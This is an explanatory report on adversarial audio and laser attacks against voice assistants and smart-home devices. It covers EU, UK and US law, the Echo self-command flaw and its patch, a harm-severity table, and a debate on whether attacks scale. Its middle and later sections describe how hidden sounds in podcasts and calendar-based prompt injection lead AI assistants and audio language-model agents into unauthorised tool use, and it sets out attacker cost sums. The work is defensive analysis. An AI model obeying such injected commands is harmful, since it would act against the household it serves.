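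Makers could reduce this burden by letting users choose the second factor. A switch operated by the head or breath can replace a button. A lock could check by radio that the user's wheelchair or phone is nearby. A carer could approve the request remotely, although the user would then depend on someone else. The assistant could also announce an action and wait ten seconds for an objection, but this fails when the house is empty or the resident can't hear it.

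The check should also depend on whether a command reduces or increases danger. Locking a door, stopping a wheelchair and calling for help should work at once, even though this allows some false alarms. Unlocking a door or starting a heater can wait for a second signal.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover most of the devices discussed here. None mentions adversarial audio, and only the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples in its legal text.

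| Law | Devices | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Most connected products, including speakers, locks and fitness bands, but not medical devices | Secure design, security updates and reporting of exploited flaws |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk AI systems only | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples |
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (2022) | Most connected consumer products | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws and a stated period of security updates |
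| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 524B | Connected medical devices whose makers apply to the regulator for authorisation | A plan for handling flaws, security patches and a list of software components |

The Cyber Resilience Act will probably matter most for smart homes. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to assess the risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable flaws and protect commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. They will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years.

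That wording is broad enough to cover a speaker that responds to ultrasonic commands, although regulators may read it as being about hacked data rather than misinterpreted sound. The act lists home voice assistants, smart locks, alarm systems and health-tracking wearables among its "important" products. Their makers must follow recognised standards or pay for an outside assessment, so the act's effect on audio attacks will depend largely on whether those standards include tests with sound.

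The reporting duty covers only flaws that criminals are using, so a researcher's demonstration on their own speaker would not trigger it. The design duties generally don't apply to products sold before December 2027, which includes all the speakers now in people's homes.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering adversarial audio attacks. Its article on robustness requires makers to address, where appropriate, inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. This requirement applies only to high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts emergency calls or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Ordinary smart speakers are not high-risk systems, and the act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes voice checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A hearing aid that cleans speech with a neural network probably counts as high-risk, because hearing aids need an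 independent assessment in the EU.

The UK's rules have applied since April 2024 and cover speakers, locks and connected smoke alarms. A speaker that carried out every ultrasonic command could still comply if it had no shared default password and its maker published the required information.

In the United States, section 524B would not cover a fitness band sold for general wellness, or the many conventional hearing aids that need no application before sale. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration went further than the law in draft guidance that listed inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats that makers of AI-based devices should consider.

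### How one flaw was disclosed and patched

The "Alexa versus Alexa" attack, in which an Echo Dot obeyed commands from its own loudspeaker, shows that owners may learn little from the official process. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the public record to 24 February 2022 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, whereas Amazon had rated the problems as medium. A score of 9.8 normally means that an attacker needs no help from the victim, but this attack required either a malicious skill that the victim started or a Bluetooth pairing from nearby. Amazon's rating seems more accurate for most homes, though not for one with a voice-operated lock.

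Amazon issued a patch, which owners could install by asking the speaker to check for updates. It blocked the most urgent threat, an attack that worked from anywhere in the world. According to HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself*, an attacker within Bluetooth range could still exploit the flaw, and a second loudspeaker nearby could still give the Echo commands. These attacks are harder to prevent, because an Echo that accepts any voice in the room will also accept one from a loudspeaker.

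Public records still don't reflect the fix. *CVE-2022-25809*, a page on the vulnerability-tracking site OpenCVE, states that the vendor has given no solution or workaround. INCIBE's entry names the third- and fourth-generation Echo Dot but no software version, so owners can't use it to find out whether their speaker has the fix.

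## Which harms are annoyances and which threaten safety

Most of the harm an attacker can do with sound in a home is annoying or costly rather than dangerous. The evidence is weakest for the few failures that could kill someone, such as a missed smoke alarm. There is no publicly documented case of anyone using adversarial audio against a household, and people who want to rob, spy on or frighten somebody usually have easier ways to do it.

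### Four questions about a harm

Four questions help to place a harm on the scale of nuisance, loss and safety:

1. Can the failure injure someone or delay help?
2. Can someone undo it?
3. Does an independent check stand in the way?
4. Would anyone notice in time?

The answers to the first two questions determine the worst plausible level of harm. A failure that can injure someone or delay help is a safety harm. Any other failure is a loss if nobody can fully reverse it, and otherwise a nuisance. The answers to the last two show how likely the failure is to reach its worst level.

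A check is independent only if the attacker's sound can't satisfy it, which rules out a spoken "yes" but allows approval on a phone. How well a spoken PIN works depends partly on how many guesses the device allows. Schneier on Security's *Fooling Voice Assistants with Lasers* (2019) relayed a report that many devices don't limit guesses, though Alexa does.

A hidden command that orders a $40 toaster is a nuisance, because it injures nobody and the customer can cancel the order. One that buys a non-refundable concert ticket costs the customer money. A purchase PIN might block either order. A confirmation email gives the customer a chance to notice the purchase, but that helps recover the money only if the order can be cancelled.

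Nassi and colleagues used a finer scale for their calendar attacks on Gemini. They scored financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately, on five levels from negligible to critical, and took the highest score as the overall impact. They rated opening a window as minor operationally, because the resident can close it, but severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident. They rated switching on a boiler as moderate for safety, the same as switching on the lights. That may be reasonable for an average household, but the ratings don't vary with who lives there.

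### Ten harms compared

The last column of this table gives the strongest evidence that sound, or a laser imitating it, can cause each harm. "In the wild" means the harm has happened to people outside research, and "real product" means researchers have shown it on a device people can buy. "Model" means they have shown it only on software, and "inferred" means it follows from how the devices work.

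| Harm | Could it injure someone or delay help? | Can someone undo it? | Independent check | Noticed in time? | Usual level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fitness-band steps | Only if a doctor relies on them | Yes | None | Perhaps not | Nuisance | Real product |
| Unwanted wake-up | No | Yes, except for uploaded speech | None, as the cloud checks the same sound | Usually, from the light | Nuisance | In the wild |
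| Purchase | No | Often, by cancelling | Optional PIN | Usually, from the order email | Loss | Real product |
| Data leak | Rarely | No | Confirmation, for some actions | Often not | Loss | Real product |
| Unlocked door | If an intruder meets someone | Not after a theft | PIN or phone on most systems | Not in an empty house | Loss | Real product |
| Heating or cooling change | If the resident is frail | Yes, if caught early | Temperature limits on some thermostats | Usually | Nuisance | Real product |
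| Missed breaking glass | Possibly | No | Other burglar-alarm sensors | Not in an empty house | Loss | Model |
| Missed smoke alarm | Yes | No | The alarm's own siren | Yes, if someone can hear the siren | Safety | Inferred |
| False emergency call | Yes, by diverting help | Yes, until help sets out | The operator | Usually, if someone is home | Nuisance, or safety if help sets out | Inferred |
| Altered hearing-aid sound | If the wearer misses a warning | Not after acting on it | None | Gibberish yes, silence perhaps not | Nuisance, or safety if it hides a warning | Model |

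Several of the "real product" entries do not involve a doctored recording. The purchases came from ordinary speech that an Echo Dot played to itself. Sugawara and colleagues unlocked doors with a laser, and a thermostat with a built-in microphone also recognised their laser commands. The undetected breaking glass is a borderline case because the small test on Google's speakers was inconclusive about the effect of noise.

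The evidence tends to get weaker as the harm gets worse. One practical reason is that researchers can leave a fitness band beside a loudspeaker for 40 minutes, but they can't hide a smoke alarm from a sleeping deaf person as an experiment. They could safely improve the evidence on the most dangerous harm in the table by testing, in an empty room, whether adversarial noise keeps a commercial smart speaker from recognising a smoke alarm.

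Research on connected devices in general has a similar gap. In *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices*, Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues (2025) graded 253 papers about attacks according to the evidence in each. They classed 112 as laboratory experiments, 51 as simulations and 85 as speculation by experts, authors or users. Only five had real-world evidence, and these may not describe crimes, because the category includes demonstrations by security researchers on real devices.

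### How circumstances change the level

A command that turns off the air conditioning is a nuisance to a healthy adult, who feels warm and turns it back on. During a heatwave, the same command could kill a frail person who lives alone, and restarting the cooling would not undo heatstroke. A limit on the temperature setting may not help if the command switches the system off. If a carer visits only in the morning, nobody may notice in time. A separate temperature sensor could alert a relative early enough to prevent serious harm.

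The harm from an accidental recording also depends on who can hear it. A recorded conversation about dinner is harmless to most families, but a recorded call to a helpline could endanger someone planning to leave a violent partner who can open the household's Alexa history. Although the table rates unwanted wake-ups as a nuisance, the main danger in this case comes from the shared account.

People who depend on sound may also have fewer ways to spot a speech recogniser's errors. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a study of attacks on these systems, raises this concern about communities that communicate mainly by audio. A sighted user may see the wrong command on a smart display, but a blind user has to rely on the spoken reply, which an attacker may have turned down.

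How serious the harm is also depends on what a device does with its readings, so Schneier worried less about fitness bands than about devices that act on their own.

An attack can also become more serious when it affects more homes. One false emergency call wastes an operator's time. If a broadcast reached a million homes and triggered a call from one in a thousand, 1,000 false calls could arrive within minutes, and people with real emergencies might have to wait.

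### Has anyone used adversarial audio against a home?

No confirmed case of malicious use has become public. Sugawara and colleagues write on their website that they have seen no sign of anyone using their laser attack maliciously. TechRadar's *This devious cyberattack can target all your smart speakers without you realizing* noted that researchers, not criminals, had revealed the near-ultrasound attack NUIT. Nassi and colleagues argue that companies underestimate the risk, but acknowledge that attacks on machine-learning systems have rarely occurred outside research.

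In November 2026, Kingsley reviewed a decade of hidden-sound research in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* and reached a similar conclusion. The only documented use against the public that Kingsley found was for advertising. In 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 12 app developers whose apps seemed to contain code that listened for inaudible signals in television sound to log what people watched. A year later, researchers identified 234 Android apps that listened for such signals and found transmitters in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities. This invaded people's privacy, but it wasn't adversarial audio, because the apps correctly decoded signals designed for them. Kingsley suspects that someone has used the laser attack maliciously, but cites no case.

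Plain speech has a longer record of setting off smart speakers. Besides the 2017 broadcasts that did so, characters in a *South Park* episode that year gave Alexa commands. According to Kaspersky's *Voice assistants hear things we don't*, viewers' Echo speakers added grotesque items to shopping carts and set alarms for 7 a.m. The programme makers did this deliberately as a joke, and everyone in the room could hear the commands.

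The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no isolated, targeted attacks have happened. A hidden command looks like an ordinary one in the device's records, and a resident who finds the door unlocked will probably assume that somebody forgot to lock it. If victims recognised and reported only one attack in 100, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 attacks all went unreported (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The lack of known cases is good evidence, however, that no large attack has happened. If one song were used to attack 1,000 homes, the chance that nobody recognised and reported it would be less than 1 in 20,000 at the same rate.

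*Hearing the Unspoken* also points out that a lack of published attacks doesn't mean there are no weaknesses to exploit. That is a good reason to keep testing devices, but it doesn't show that criminals are interested in the weaknesses researchers find.

### Cheaper ways to cause the same harm

A burglar can break a window in seconds. Unlocking a door with a laser from a distance would require a clear view of a smart speaker's microphone and equipment that Sugawara and colleagues priced at roughly $580, excluding the tripod and telescope. The attack would also work only if the household had a compatible lock with voice unlocking turned on, and the burglar might need its PIN. The laser's main advantage is that it leaves no broken glass, which might delay discovery or complicate an insurance claim.

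Someone who wants to get in unnoticed can steal a password instead of attacking the microphone. With the household's login, an attacker in another country may be able to unlock doors, watch cameras and read message histories, without dealing with echo, distance or background noise. The attacker can also try the same stolen password on many accounts, whereas a laser has to be aimed at one speaker at a time. A second login step, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, makes password theft less useful, and the service may alert the owner when a new device logs in.

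Criminals already attack home devices through their internet connections on a large scale. Brown and colleagues cite 77.9 million malware attacks on connected devices in the first half of 2023, up from 57 million a year earlier. Such counts probably include many failed automated attempts, but they show where criminals put their effort. About three quarters of the attack papers in the review also concern networks.

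In domestic abuse, the attacker often needs no technical skill. A partner may have set up the lock, cameras and thermostat, and may still control the account after moving out. They can then turn off the heating or listen to recordings through the official app, and the system will treat every action as legitimate. Brown and colleagues include domestic abuse among the crimes that researchers link to connected devices, and *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* (Andi Brown, 2025) focuses on it. Removing the former partner from every account will usually protect the household better than a more robust speech recogniser.

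Laskov's *Infect a smart home network to control and spy on everything* describes research from October 2026 on Matter, a standard that connects smart-home products from different makers. An attacker with brief access to the home extracts one device's credentials and replaces the device with an impostor, which can spy on and control the network undetected for a long time. The researchers found seven weaknesses in the standard itself, so the attack doesn't depend on a fault in one maker's product. The attack takes more skill than using a shared account, but it could keep working after the victim had changed every password.

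Even an attacker who wants to use sound may not need adversarial audio. *BarrierBypass* (2023) studies ordinary spoken commands sent through physical barriers from out of sight. If nobody is home to hear them, the attacker can play these commands from a loudspeaker outside the door without disguising them.

### The case that these attacks are laboratory curiosities

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues question whether attackers would need small, hidden changes. They point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

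They apply the same reasoning to a voice assistant that unlocks a security system or buys something. In their view, hiding the command in adversarial audio is useful only when someone is listening and the assistant stays quiet. In an empty house, the attacker can use ordinary speech, and if the assistant answers aloud, its reply reveals the command to anyone at home.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Their paper covers machine learning in general, so it is only indirect evidence about smart speakers. *BarrierBypass* suggests that makers of voice assistants may ignore hidden commands for a similar reason. It cites a 2021 study which found that many such attacks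 are too inaccurate, and transfer too poorly between systems, to work in practice.

Kaspersky, a security company, took the same view of homes, writing that covert control of assistants worked only in laboratory conditions and that hiding commands in recordings was hardly worth the effort. Loynds wrote in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (July 2026) that most known attacks on Alexa devices need physical access or rely on flaws that Amazon has already fixed. That is less reassuring about ultrasound and laser attacks, which exploit the microphone itself and can work without anyone touching the speaker.

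Later attacks have weakened some of the sceptics' technical objections. In 2018, Cornelius Raths, a data scientist at Veritone, argued in Speech Technology's *When Dolphins Attack* that an ultrasonic transmitter had to be extremely close to its target, but NUIT has since worked from a television 3.5 metres away. Raths also said that a perturbation works with only one particular utterance, but AudioHijack's sounds work with many requests. The third objection, that the attacker needs access to the model, still applies to AudioHijack. Raths warned that attacks without such access could become a larger problem, and overlapping voice commands have since hijacked commercial models in simulated tests.

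The argument that spoken replies alert the user to an attack has also weakened. An attacker can sometimes turn down the volume first. In a podcast attack, the user has asked the assistant to process the recording and expects an answer, so a reply doesn't seem suspicious unless it mentions the extra action the attacker triggered.

### The case that reuse and reach change the sums

The opposing argument is that attacks can scale. Meng Chen, who led the AudioHijack study, stresses in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* that an attacker can reuse a finished sound at any time. In 2018, Scott Amyx, an investor who specialises in connected devices, took the threat more seriously than Raths did, warning in the same Speech Technology article that malicious commands could endanger lives, property and financial transactions.

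A burglar has to prepare for each house, while a sound hidden in a popular recording can reach many listeners for one initial cost:

expected profit = *N* × *p* × *g* − *F*

Here *N* is the number of listeners, *p* the chance that the attack succeeds against any one of them, *g* the gain from each success and *F* the cost of preparing and distributing the sound. Suppose *F* is $5,000 and *g* is $100. An attacker who targets one home loses money even if the attack is certain to succeed. With a million listeners, the attacker needs to succeed against one in 20,000 to break even. At one in 10,000, the attack succeeds 100 times and makes a profit of $5,000.

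Preparing these attacks is also getting easier. Chen and colleagues published their code, and their method can work with less material than they used in their main tests. When they trained sounds for the model Voxtral-Mini on only 20 example requests, the attack still succeeded in at least 64% of trials. A 7.5-second recording was enough for it to succeed in at least 63%.

An attacker gains more from hijacking an assistant that can read email, make payments and operate a boiler than from one that only plays music. Chen and colleagues also point to online meetings, where an attacker could take part and supply the sound, and to personal AI agents that fetch audio from websites and messages by themselves, so that nobody has to choose to play the recording. The researchers describe these as plausible scenarios and did not test them.

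Nassi and colleagues say their calendar attack shows that attacks on real assistants don't need expert knowledge, costly hardware or access to the model. They score an attack's likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. By their definitions, the calendar attack scores about 2.5, which they call very likely. Applying the same definitions to AudioHijack against an assistant whose parameters are secret gives roughly 1.7, or moderately likely.

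Even that score may be too high, because averaging lets good scores on other criteria offset AudioHijack's 0 for knowledge of the target. An attacker without the target model's parameters has to rely on a sound made for another model.

The calendar attack supports both sides of the dispute. It shows that hijacking an assistant can have physical consequences in a home, but also that an attacker can do it with text, which takes less effort than using sound.

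### Evidence that bears on the dispute

The sceptics are more convincing about a break-in at one house, because each extra requirement makes the attack less likely to work and a burglar gains little from using sound instead of force. A stalker who has no account access and wants to go unnoticed might gain more from it, but would still need the right device and a way to reach its microphone.

There is more reason to worry about assistants that process recordings, because AudioHijack's sounds often made commercial voice agents misuse tools in tests. But the sounds rarely got the least closely related agent to pass on the attacker's link, so a fraud that depended on an exact web address would be less likely to succeed.

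Whether this extends to smart speakers depends partly on whether the sounds can still work when played aloud in a room. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* offers some evidence that they can. The researchers played adversarial noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it with an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model, which produced responses they had chosen. They argue that an attacker could reach many users this way. But they had access to the model's parameters, and the model was not part of a home assistant with a wake word, noise filtering and tools.

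A broadcast also gives investigators a copy of the evidence. Amazon can already stop many speakers from responding when the same sound wakes them at once, but this defence may miss podcasts, which people play at different times, and recordings that someone asks an assistant to summarise, which don't need a wake word. The attacker's profit depends heavily on how quickly someone notices. If a company blocked the recording in the earlier example after a tenth of the million listeners had heard it, the attack would succeed only 10 times and the attacker would lose $4,000.

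The most useful experiment that has not been done would play a reusable sound across ordinary living rooms to current Alexa+ and Gemini for Home speakers, and count how often it caused an action that cost money or opened something. The makers could also search their records for unusual commands that many customers' devices received while playing the same recording. The EU's reporting duty might reveal a real campaign, if the maker recognised it as an attack.
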